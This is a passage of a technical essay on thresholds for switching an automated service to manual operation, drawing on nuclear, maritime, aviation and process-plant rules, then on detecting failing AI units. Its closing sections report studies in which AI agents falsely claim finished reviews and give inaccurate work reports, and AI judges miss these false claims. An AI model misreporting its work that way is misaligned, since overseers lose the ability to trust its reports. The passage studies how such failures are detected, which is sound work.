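A strict threshold limits what the operator can lose by misjudging h. In the table above, k = 10 yields 544 tasks an hour whatever the value of h, because staff take over as soon as any unit fails. With k = 3, the average is about 900 − 100h, which is far higher if failures are harmless but falls without limit as h grows and is negative once h exceeds 9. An operator who knows little about how the units fail, as with a new system, has good reason to give up some output for protection against a large loss.

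An automatic stop at a fixed limit covers faults that nobody has foreseen. According to the SEC, a Knight Capital trading desk mistakenly generated prices from test data in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system, but did not broadly consider whether it could stop erroneous orders that came from other systems or had other causes. When its order router failed ten months later, unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router, and Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. An automatic stop at the limit would have halted the router's trading without anyone knowing the cause.

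Staff can apply a strict count quickly and check afterwards whether they followed it. Estimating h and the share of failed units they have found is much harder during an incident, and someone who wants to keep the service running can easily choose favourable estimates. More frequent handovers would also give staff practice at manual work, though scheduled drills can do that at less cost.

### The case for a lenient threshold

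The main argument for a lenient threshold is that a strict one wastes output when failed units merely stop. Another is that the handover itself can be dangerous, a risk nuclear engineers have tried to measure. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so shutting it down when the cooling systems have failed makes the plant depend on those same systems.

In *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown*, Mankamo, Kim and Samanta (1993) compared the risks of shutting down and continuing to run the Grand Gulf nuclear plant in Mississippi while its standby water system was being repaired. With one of the system's three parts out of service, shutting down was safer if the repair would take more than about three days. With two out, continuing to run raised the rate of core damage by a factor of about 160, but shutting down was still about twice as risky over an average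 repair time. With all three out, shutting down was about three times as risky as continuing. More failures can therefore be a reason to keep running if the switch to manual operation depends on what has failed. The same could happen in an office where staff need the failed system's records to do the work by hand.

Such comparisons are sensitive to their assumptions. *Issue 59*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes an earlier estimate for a reactor that had lost two emergency cooling systems. If the repair took one day, shutting down was about 1.6 times as risky as continuing, but if it took two days, continuing was riskier. The result also depends on rounding. The analysis divides 0.07 dangerous events a year among 12 shutdowns and rounds the answer up from 0.006 to 0.01. Without the rounding, the break-even repair time falls from about 1.6 days to 0.9, so shutting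 down becomes slightly safer even for a one-day repair.

Mankamo and colleagues also warn against basing the rule on numbers alone. If a plant were allowed more time to repair several failures than to repair one, its staff might have an incentive to declare a second failure when they ran out of time to repair the first. Staff also should not attempt a repair until the deadline and then shut down anyway, they write, because the plant then runs both the risk of operating with the failure and the risk of shutting down. If a long repair is clearly unavoidable, they recommend deciding on the shutdown as soon as possible.

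Staff may ignore a rule that is too strict, as has happened in aviation. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, found that pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Pilots considered the criteria unrealistic, and managers largely did not enforce them. A rule that staff ignore this often gives little of the protection that justifies its strictness. Staff might also ignore the example's threshold of k = 8, which requires a handover about three times a week.

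Going around also has risks. Flight crews told the Flight Safety Foundation's go-around project that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. The Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) puts unstable approaches at about 4% of all approaches. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable, and about 12 of those end in a go-around. Going around from every unstable approach would add 388 go-arounds, of which about 39 might be hazardous in this sense.

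The risk of landing anyway is harder to estimate. Blajev and Curtis cite a finding that a go-around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. They also say that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, but they appear to have applied the 83% to every accident during approach and landing. Their principle matches the break-even rule, that pilots should go around only when continuing is riskier. They preferred a somewhat more lenient rule that pilots would follow. They proposed revising the criteria, because they thought the existing ones might encourage go-arounds from approaches of very low risk, while setting compliance targets and following up every unstable landing.

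A strict threshold can also overload the fallback it relies on, as Waymo's confirmation rule did before the company loosened it. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, instead wants the government to make sure that companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. A company can both loosen its threshold and add backup staff, but a strict threshold is safe only if the staff can handle the workload on the worst day.

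The arguments on each side apply to different kinds of failure, so an operator can use a lenient threshold for failures that only reduce output and a strict one for failures that do damage. *PCRAFT* (2022), a method for planning the capacity of server clusters, treats a lack of working servers and silently wrong answers as separate problems, and calls a service dependable only if it guards against both. In the example, the operator could let the automation run with as few as three working units if the others have stopped or are isolated, but switch to manual operation after the first or second silent failure that nobody can locate.

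### When stopping the service is better than either

If undone work does no harm, a source of results is worth using only while the share that is wrong stays below

1 / (1 + h)

With h = 9, the limit is 10%. If two of ten evenly loaded units fail silently, the automation's rate of uncaught errors is 20%. If the staff's rate is 12%, both do more harm than good, and the operator should stop the service until one of the rates falls below the limit. If undone tasks also do harm, the limit rises to (1 + u) / (1 + h), so stopping is less often the right choice.

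Stopping can also be the best choice while staff get ready to take over. With two silent failures, h = 9 and a demand of 700, each hour of continued automation produces 560 correct results and 140 wrong ones, a net loss equal to the value of 700 correct tasks. If staff need an hour to start, the operator should stop the automation immediately and accept an hour with no output.

Envoy can be set to send requests to no servers, which is a form of stopping. Envoy's documentation recommends this setting for services that tend to fail completely, because it takes load off the struggling servers sooner, but advises against it for services that usually still complete some requests when weakened.

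Some services can't stop quickly. On the day of the San Francisco power cut, Waymo said at 4 p.m. that it was still operating. It paused the service at 6 p.m., 14 minutes after the mayor's message about the fire truck. Its chief executive later wrote that the last of the reported cars had been out of the way before 7 p.m. Some cars had to pull over where they were because of the traffic. The operator of such a service has to include the time and risk of stopping in the comparison, as with any other handover.

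## Rules already used in nuclear plants, ships, aircraft and process plants

Some industries have written switching rules for decades. Most of these rules set a limit in advance on how much equipment can be out of service, for how long, or in what conditions, and few require staff to work out a break-even point while equipment is failing.

### Nuclear plants and the repair deadline

A reactor typically has two or more *trains* of emergency cooling equipment, each with its own pumps, valves and power supply. This redundancy meets a requirement, set out in NRC's *Item B-4*, that a plant be able to cope with a major loss of cooling water even if outside power fails and another single fault disables part of the safety equipment. If one of two trains is under repair, the plant can handle such an accident only if the other train works.

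The *technical specifications*, which are the operating limits in a nuclear plant's licence, set how long the plant may run with failed equipment. This period is called the *allowed outage time*, or *completion time* in newer documents. Under one NRC specification for a boiling-water reactor, staff have seven days to restore a failed low-pressure cooling subsystem. If they miss that deadline, they have 12 hours to bring the reactor to Mode 3, a shutdown state in which the water is still hot.

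The allowed times vary widely. An older set of NRC specifications allows one high-pressure injection pump to be out of service for 24 hours, but one injection tank for only one hour. Another NRC entry allows 14 days without the high-pressure injection system if several other cooling systems work. Staff have to test those systems immediately and repeat some of the tests every day. The tests make sense because standby equipment can fail without anyone noticing, and whatever disabled the first system may have affected the others.

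When the NRC took up the question in the 1970s, the times rested mainly on engineering judgement, according to NRC's *Item B-61*. Plants can now support a change with a risk estimate, for which NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) gives guidance. Let R₀ be the yearly rate of core damage with all equipment available, R₁ the rate with one train out, and T the length of the outage in years. The outage then adds a risk of

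(R₁ − R₀) × T

Suppose that losing a train raises the rate from 1 to 6 in 100,000 a year. A three-day outage then adds a risk of about 0.4 in a million, and a seven-day outage about 1 in a million. A regulator that accepted one in a million per outage could allow the full week. The NRC has prepared a model application for extending the allowed outage from 72 hours to seven days for one train of the sprays that cool the reactor building at one family of plants. The formula covers only the risk of continuing to operate. The Grand Gulf study showed that shutting down can be riskier when the failed equipment is also needed for the shutdown.

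A deadline for each outage does not limit total outage time. Suppose two trains each have a 1% chance of failing when needed and are each out for repair 1% of the time, never both at once. The chance that neither works is about 3 in 10,000, and two-thirds of that comes from times when one train is under repair. NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issue B-61* puts the share due to allowed outages at 20% to 80% for real emergency cooling systems. NRC staff considered capping cumulative outage time, but when they analyzed four plants they found too little benefit to justify a cap. The same document calls that analysis inadequate for resolving the issue, and the staff had not estimated its uncertainty.

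The NRC now also lets plants apply to use completion times based on risk calculations. In December 2016 the NRC met the industry to discuss its concerns about the scheme, most of which involved cases where every train of a system was out. A calculation can give a long deadline in such a case if an accident is unlikely, even though nothing would be left to deal with one. The conventional rules are much stricter for these failures. A reactor with no working emergency diesel generator has to shut down within 12 hours, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*.

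### Ships that must survive the next failure

Drilling and diving ships often have to stay in one place without anchors. In *dynamic positioning*, a computer holds the ship there by controlling its propellers, or thrusters. The UN's shipping agency, the IMO, divides these ships into three classes in its *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017). A class 1 ship may lose position after a single fault. A class 2 ship must hold position after any single fault in an active part, such as a generator or thruster. A class 3 ship must also hold position after a fire or flood in any one compartment.

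Ships in classes 2 and 3 need *consequence analysis* software, which continuously checks whether the ship could hold its position in the present wind, waves and current after the worst single failure. It raises an alarm if the remaining thrusters would be too weak. Under the IMO guidelines, crews should end work that requires class 2 or 3 once the ship could no longer hold its position after such a failure, allowing for worsening weather and the time needed to stop safely.

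For example, a ship might have six thrusters, each able to produce 100 kilonewtons of thrust, with three on each of two power systems. The worst failure would disable one power system and leave 300 kilonewtons. If the weather requires 250 kilonewtons, the crew can work. If it requires 320, the alarm sounds, even though all six thrusters are working and the ship is using only a little more than half its thrust. After one thruster fails, the limit drops from 300 to 200 kilonewtons, because the worst failure would now disable the three thrusters on the other power system.

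The same rule gives a threshold for the ten-unit service. If D is demand, c the output of one unit, and w the number of units that the worst single failure would remove, then

k = D / c + w

with D / c rounded up. Suppose that each power supply feeds two units, so w = 2. At the normal demand of 700 tasks an hour, the threshold is nine units. At 250 an hour, it is five. The operator acts while the service can still meet demand, which is much earlier than the break-even rule requires if failed units simply stop.

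The alarm can come late. *DP Consequence Analysis* (2022), a note from the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), explains that the software averages out brief changes in thrust and often waits before sounding the alarm. The classification society DNV recommends three one-minute checks before the alarm sounds. There is typically no earlier warning, and in some incidents a run of large waves pushed the ship out of position before the alarm sounded. The analysis also depends on its setup, because an engineer has to enter the worst failure that applies to that particular ship. IMCA therefore advises against relying on it alone.

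Crews also use *activity-specific operating guidelines*, which set limits for the weather, the equipment and the ship's movement during a particular job. They are commonly colour-coded tables in which green means normal work, blue means reassessing the risk, yellow means stopping work and preparing to leave, and red means leaving at once. The limits should be strict enough that the crew stops work before the consequence alarm sounds. IMCA's *DP drill scenario* suggests that this doesn't always happen, since its questions include whether it is desirable to keep working during the alarm and whether the operator should be ignoring and cancelling it.

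The IMO guidelines call for an independent joystick and separate thruster levers, so a ship's crew can steer manually if the positioning computer fails. But both use the same thrusters as the computer, so switching to manual control doesn't help if there is too little thrust. In that case the fallback is to stop work and move away, which the crew must begin while there is still enough thrust to do it safely.

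### Aircraft, before and after take-off

An airline's *minimum equipment list* names the items that can be out of order when an aircraft departs, and the conditions that apply. It usually also sets a repair deadline, commonly three, ten or 120 days. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, gives a routine example. An Airbus A330 had a faulty selection key on one of its three radio panels. An engineer in Rio de Janeiro swapped that panel with another, and the list allowed the aircraft to leave. The fault did not affect the flight.

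Such a list can be strict because an aircraft on the ground can stay there. In the air, the A330 instead steps down through several *control laws*, the rules its computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from pitching the aircraft up so far that the wings lose lift, which is called a stall. Alternate law removes this protection but keeps a stall warning. In direct law, the stick controls the surfaces directly.

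Airspeed helps determine which law applies. Three *pitot probes*, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, supply three separate speed calculations, and the flight-control computers use the middle value. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers discard it and average the rest. If the remaining two then disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate law. They also switch if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in a second.

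The aircraft with the faulty radio panel was Air France flight 447 to Paris. At 2:10:05 a.m. Universal Time on June 1, 2009, over the Atlantic, its autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked its airspeed probes. The automatic thrust control also disconnected, and the aircraft changed to alternate law. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the system reacted as designed. Without a reliable speed reading, it gave control to the two co-pilots, whose captain had just left for a rest.

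The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The other pilot noticed the loss of speed readings 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but neither applied the procedure for it. The procedure was to set a known pitch and thrust and fly level while they worked out which readings were wrong. About a minute after the disconnection, all three displayed speeds agreed again. By then the aircraft had climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed to 185 knots, and the stall warning was sounding. The pilot flying continued to pull the nose up. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

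The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. It sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall was getting worse, because the computers treat the angle of the airflow as invalid when measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning returned. BEA also lists as a factor the lack of a clear display showing that the measured speeds disagreed.

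According to the BEA report, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the startle effect and emotional shock of the autopilot disconnecting can explain the pilot's excessive inputs. The co-pilots had practised the unreliable airspeed procedure in a simulator the previous season, but they had not been trained at high altitude in either that procedure or manual flying. In 17 similar events that BEA examined, the crews survived, but they had also rarely used the procedure, and many had thought the stall warning inconsistent with their situation. Losing reliable airspeed readings therefore did not make a crash inevitable, but the industry had relied on a procedure that crews seldom followed.

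Ice could also block all three probes in the same cloud, which would be a common-cause failure. If ice had given two probes similar wrong readings, the vote could have rejected the correct one. The IMO guidelines address this problem for ships in classes 2 and 3, which need at least three independent ways of measuring position, not all of the same type.

A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, but an appeals court convicted both on May 21, 2026, and fined each the maximum of €225,000. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that the accusations concerned training and warnings about the probes, and that both companies said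 they would appeal.

### Process plants and voting sensors

A chemical plant may use sensors to shut a valve automatically when pressure gets too high. With a single sensor, one fault can shut the plant down unnecessarily or prevent a shutdown in an emergency. Engineers therefore install several sensors and use M-out-of-N voting, in which the plant shuts down, or *trips*, when at least M of the N sensors indicate that pressure is too high.

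A false trip corresponds to a false switch, and a dangerous failure to a missed one. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives approximate formulas for both. Let λ_D be the yearly rate at which a sensor develops a hidden fault that would stop it from calling for a trip, and T the time in years between tests that reveal such faults. Let λ_S be the yearly rate at which a sensor wrongly calls for a trip, and r the time in years needed to repair it. If sensors fail independently:

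| Arrangement | Chance of failing in an emergency | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λ_D T / 2 | λ_S |
| One-out-of-two | (λ_D T)² / 3 | 2λ_S |
| Two-out-of-two | λ_D T | 2λ_S² r |
| Two-out-of-three | (λ_D T)² | 6λ_S² r |

A fault that arises at a random moment between tests stays hidden for half the interval on average, which gives T / 2 for one sensor. In a two-out-of-two arrangement, a fault in either sensor blocks the trip, so the chance doubles. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, both sensors must fail. A two-out-of-three arrangement has three pairs of sensors that could fail together, so its chance is three times that of one-out-of-two. For a false trip in a two-out-of-three arrangement, any of the three sensors can fail first, and either of the other two must then fail before the repair is finished, which gives 3λ_S × 2λ_S r.

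*Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives the one-out-of-two result as 4/3 × p² plus a term for common causes, where p is the chance that a single sensor has failed. The first term is larger than p² because both sensors' chances of having failed are highest at the same time, just before a test.

Suppose that each sensor develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 50 years and gives a false trip signal once in 20 years. Staff test the sensors every year and take 88 hours, or 0.01 years, to repair a sensor that has given a false signal. The next table also shows the results with a beta factor of 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each sensor's failures affect all the sensors.

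| Arrangement | Fails in an emergency | With β = 0.1 | Years between false trips | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 20 |
| One-out-of-two | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 900 | 10 | 10 |
| Two-out-of-two | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 198 |
| Two-out-of-three | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 760 | 6,700 | 195 |

One-out-of-two is the safest arrangement but doubles the false trips of a single sensor. Two-out-of-two nearly eliminates false trips but is twice as likely as a single sensor to miss an emergency. When failures that affect several sensors at once are included, two-out-of-three is almost as safe as one-out-of-two and has about a twentieth as many false trips.

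False trips can also make a plant less safe. Ye warns that staff who no longer trust a system may bypass it, and that each restart is another chance for human error. The very long intervals between false trips in the table also depend on quick repairs. A formula in the *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, a refining industry magazine, in effect treats a sensor that wrongly signals a trip as staying in place for half the test interval. On that basis, with the rates used here and independent failures, a two-out-of-three system would trip falsely once in 150 years instead of once in 6,700.

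When the system detects that one of three sensors has failed, the designer can choose how it treats that sensor's vote. If it counts the vote as a vote to trip, either remaining sensor can stop the plant (one-out-of-two). If it ignores the vote, both remaining sensors must agree to stop the plant (two-out-of-two). During an 88-hour repair, the first choice has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a false trip. The second raises the chance of missing an emergency, if one occurs, from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 50, excluding common-cause failures.

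A plant that can stop safely has good reason to make the first choice. If a second sensor fails, the plant can trip at once or run on the last sensor for a short, fixed time while staff make repairs. A sensor stuck at a normal reading is harder to deal with, because if nobody notices it, the plant is running on a two-out-of-two arrangement that nobody chose.

### What each rule assumes about the fallback

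| Rule | Example | Fallback | What the operator relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of units | Minimum equipment list | Keep the aircraft on the ground | The listed items are enough for a safe flight |
| Time limit | Nuclear safety train | Shut down the reactor | Another failure is unlikely before the deadline, and enough cooling remains |
| Distance from the next failure | Positioning of ships | Stop work and move away | The crew has time to stop, and the software has the right worst case |
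| Vote | Pressure sensors in a plant | Stop the process | Most sensors are right, and stopping is safe |
| Vote | Airspeed on the A330 | Pilots fly by hand | Most sensors are right, and the pilots are ready |

*System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (Tordeux, Julitz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *fail-safe* systems, which go to a safe state after a fault, from *fail-operational* systems, which continue to work in full. A chemical process that can safely stop is fail-safe. A reactor can stop its chain reaction but still needs cooling, and a ship can stop drilling but may need thrust to move away. An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state within seconds, so a designer who gives control to the pilots must know that they can take it immediately.

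A time limit suits equipment that rarely fails. If a nuclear plant's remaining train fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of losing it during a seven-day repair is under 2%. In the ten-unit service, each unit runs for 90 hours on average before failing. With seven units left and no repairs, there is an 85% chance that another will fail within a day. A one-day deadline would do little to protect the service, and it would be better to keep enough spare units to survive the next failure.

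Voting would protect the service against isolated wrong results but cut its capacity by two-thirds. If three units did each task and the service used the majority answer, ten units could complete at most 333 tasks an hour, barely more than the 300 that staff manage. Plants can afford to vote on sensor readings because a third sensor costs little compared with a false trip. The operator of the example service could use voting only for the few tasks where a wrong result would do the most harm.

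Any rule that relies on spare equipment works only if the system can switch to it. NASA's spacecraft engineers found numerous supposedly redundant systems that failed to switch to their backup. Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Redundancy Switching Analysis* (1995) estimates that an initial design has about a 10% chance of such a hidden dependence between the main unit and its backup. If one in ten of the one-out-of-two arrangements above had a defect that left it no better than a single sensor, the average chance of missing an emergency would rise from 1 in 7,500 to about 1 in 900. The laboratory recommends tracing every circuit that the two units share and checking, part by part, whether a fault could block the switch.

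## Telling that the threshold has been crossed

A threshold such as k = 7 is useful only if the operator knows how many units are working. Stopped units are easy to count, but the operator has to infer silent failures from signals that sometimes appear when every unit is working and are sometimes absent when several have failed. A more sensitive alarm leads to fewer missed switches to manual operation but more unnecessary ones.

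### How strong the evidence has to be

*On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems* (Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues, 2008) derives the best alarm setting for a main system with one backup. One example is the Swedish fighter aircraft Gripen, in which a monitor compares two navigation systems to decide when to use the backup.

Let p₁ be the chance that the main system fails, and p₂ the chance that the backup fails before anyone can do repairs. Let D be the chance that the alarm sounds if the main system has failed, and F the chance that it sounds if the main system is sound. The whole system fails if the main system fails without an alarm, which has probability p₁(1 − D). It also fails if the alarm sounds, rightly or wrongly, and the backup then fails. If the backup's failures are independent of the alarm, this has probability p₂(p₁D + (1 − p₁)F). The total is

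p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂F − p₁(1 − p₂)D

The risk is linear in F and D, so each extra percentage point of false alarms adds a fixed amount, and each extra point of detection removes a fixed amount. Now take one possible piece of evidence, such as a particular gap between two readings. A rule that switches on it adds the evidence's probability under a sound system to F and its probability under a fault to D. This lowers the total risk only if

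(probability under a fault) / (probability when sound) > (1 − p₁)p₂ / (p₁(1 − p₂)) ≈ p₂ / p₁

The left side is the *likelihood ratio*, and the approximation holds when both failure probabilities are small.

Suppose p₁ = 0.01. If p₂ = 0.05, the limit is 5.2, so the operator should switch only if the signals are at least about five times as likely under a fault as when the main system is sound. If p₂ = 0.001, the limit is 0.1. The operator should then switch even without evidence of a fault, because the backup is a tenth as likely to fail, and should stay on the main system only if the signals are at least ten times as likely when it is sound.

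The table compares two alarm settings with never switching and always switching.

| Rule | Chance of system failure, p₂ = 0.05 | Chance of system failure, p₂ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Alarm with D = 90%, F = 5% | 0.39% | 0.11% |
| Alarm with D = 97%, F = 20% | 1.07% | 0.05% |
| Always switch | 5.00% | 0.10% |

The more sensitive alarm is the best of the four rules with the good backup, but worse than no alarm with the poor one.

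Gustafsson and colleagues also describe two arrangements in which a detector is useless because the same configuration is better whether or not the alarm sounds. In the first, the main configuration fails only if sensors 1 and 2 both fail, and an alarm about sensor 1 makes the system rely on sensor 3 alone. If sensor 2 is more reliable than sensor 3, switching raises the risk even when the alarm is correct, so the system should never switch. In the second, the main configuration fails if either sensor 1 or sensor 2 fails. If sensor 3 is more reliable than sensor 2, switching lowers the risk even when the alarm is false, so the system should always use sensor 3.

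Similarly, in the ten-unit service, an alarm for the first stopped unit helps the repair technician but can't improve the switching decision, because the nine remaining units still complete far more tasks than the staff can. An alarm can't improve the decision at night either, when demand is 250 tasks an hour and accurate staff do at least as well as the automation in any state.

The formula treats every system failure as equally bad and a switch to a sound backup as free. If the costs differ, the same reasoning gives a limit of

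(chance that the system is sound / chance of a fault) × (cost of a false switch / cost of a missed switch)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that six of the ten units are failing silently, and that otherwise all ten are sound. Switching to manual when all ten are sound loses 400 tasks an hour. If each wrong result undoes one correct result, failing to switch when the six are faulty loses 440 tasks an hour, so switching is justified only if the evidence is at least about 90 times more likely with the fault than without it. If each wrong result undoes nine correct ones, failing to switch loses 3,800 tasks an hour, and the evidence needs to be only about ten times more likely.

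### How many results to check by hand

The most direct evidence comes from staff checking a sample of finished work. Suppose a sound unit gets 2% of its tasks wrong and a degraded one 10%. An error is then five times as likely from a degraded unit as from a sound one, and a correct result is 0.92 times as likely. Two errors in ten checks therefore give a likelihood ratio of 5² × 0.92⁸, or about 13, in favor of degradation. Four errors in 20 checks give about 160.

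If the operator fixes the number of checks in advance, the binomial formula gives the chance of each mistake.

| Results checked | Raise the alarm at | False alarm if the rate is 2% | Missed if the rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 errors | 6.0% | 39% |
| 65 | 4 errors | 4.1% | 10% |
| 170 | 9 errors | 0.8% | 1.0% |

It takes 65 checks to tell a 2% error rate from a 10% one with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. An operator who updates the likelihood ratio after every check can usually stop sooner. Stopping when the ratio rises to 18 or falls to 0.105 gives about the same chances of a false alarm and a miss, and takes an average of roughly 40 checks for a sound unit and 30 for a degraded one.

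Checking a sample of results can be a slow way to detect a degraded unit. If staff check one result in ten from a unit that handles 70 tasks an hour, they need more than nine hours to reach 65 checks, and by then a unit with a 10% error rate has produced about 65 wrong results. If each check takes a minute, checking ten units at this rate takes 70 minutes of staff time every hour. Staff also miss errors, and if they catch only half, a 10% error rate looks like 5%.

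A faulty unit is easier to detect when staff record which unit produced each result. If one of ten units goes from a 2% error rate to 10%, the average for the service rises only from 2% to 2.8%. Detecting that rise in a pooled sample takes about 3,000 checks. Checking 65 results from each unit takes 650 checks in total and also identifies the faulty one.

Units that get everything wrong are much easier to find. Two checks on each of the ten units, 20 in all, will identify every such unit, and a sound unit has only a 0.04% chance of failing both of its checks. Checking 20 results picked at random from the whole service gives a much less precise estimate. If six are wrong, the best estimate is three failed units, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one to five, which may be too wide to tell whether the service is below its threshold.

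### Test tasks with known answers

An operator can also send each unit tasks with known answers, so that checking is automatic. The same sample sizes apply if the operator looks only at the error rate. Comparing each unit's answers with its own earlier ones takes far fewer tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows this for language models.

A method based on McNemar's 1947 test counts only the tasks whose result changed. If the model has not become worse, a changed result is as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Suppose a unit repeats 1,000 test tasks and 100 results change, 60 for the worse and 40 for the better. Accuracy has fallen by two percentage points. A split at least this bad has a 2.8% chance of arising by luck, so the decline is probably real. If accuracy were near 50% and the operator compared only the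 two accuracy figures, treating them as independent, that chance would appear to be about 19%.

Small rounding differences can change some of a model's results even when nothing is wrong. If 10% of results change, the operator needs about 950 test tasks to have a 90% chance of detecting a three-point drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues found that the method could detect drops as small as 0.3%. They recommend removing tasks whose results are unlikely to change, since those use resources without adding information.

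An operator who rents a model from another company may not know when it changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 rented model services over more than four months. Each check requested a single word fragment and recorded the probabilities the model assigned. The checks found 37 suspected changes in 29 services. They can detect that a model changed but not whether its answers became worse, so an operator could use them to decide when to run the longer set of test tasks.

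Test tasks can miss a fault that affects only unfamiliar work or lies on a route the test requests don't take, so they can supplement checks on real output but not replace them.

### Disagreement between units

If two units give different answers to the same task, at least one is probably wrong, and an operator can notice this without knowing the right answer. The operator can also compare the steps the units take. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a run whose sequence of tool calls departed from a reference run was nearly three times as likely to fail, and 60% of the departures occurred in the first two steps. When failures are rare, such a departure has a likelihood ratio of at most three, which is too weak on its own for an operator whose limit is five.

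*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran the same agent repeatedly and used disagreement between the runs to predict failure. This signal ranked a failed case as riskier than a successful one 62% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can score well merely by recognising hard tasks, even if it cannot tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task. An operator relying on such a predictor might switch to manual operation because a difficult batch of work had arrived. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, however, disagreement was still linked to errors after allowing for task difficulty.

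Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of independent judges. If n models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, that number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Giving each of five small models two kinds of prompt produced ten judges. The correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, ten units would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

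When two systems make the same error, comparing their outputs may not reveal it. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct link between them.

A weaker model can be a useful check on a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8, but the most accurate majority vote came from three leading models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models to show that the number of units that must object before the operator acts depends on how correlated the units' errors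 are and on the harm done by a false alarm or a missed failure.

### What a unit reports about itself

The unit's own report on whether it finished its work is the easiest signal to get, but one of the weakest. In Kraishan's tests, models were only 2.2 times as likely to report a problem when a tool had returned a plausible wrong value as when the tool had worked.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents built on 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, then comparing their final reports with records of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Together, these two outcomes made up between 59% (Claude Opus 5) and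 96% (GPT-5.6-luna) of each model's incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to be demanding, so these rates shouldn't be applied to all work, and newer models may do better. But errors were also frequent in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. Among claims that agents later admitted were wrong, 69% overstated how well the task had gone.

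Asking another AI model to judge whether the work succeeded may not help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five models as judges of customer-service agents. Given a false claim of success and a real success, none picked out the false claim more than 65% of the time, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as proof. A simple program that counted words and word pairs reached 83% on tasks it had not seen, though the patterns it learned may not carry over to another service.

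Checking claims against records works better. Yang and colleagues gave a detector the agent's report, the full record of its work, and a list of common kinds of false claim. The detector scored 93% on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when given only a general request to look for false claims. In Advani's data, agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of failed airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks differed in other ways, so the independent check may not explain the whole gap. For the ten-unit service, it is safer to count a refund as complete when it appears in the payment records than when the agent reports it.

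### Complaints, and the faults Anthropic took weeks to recognise

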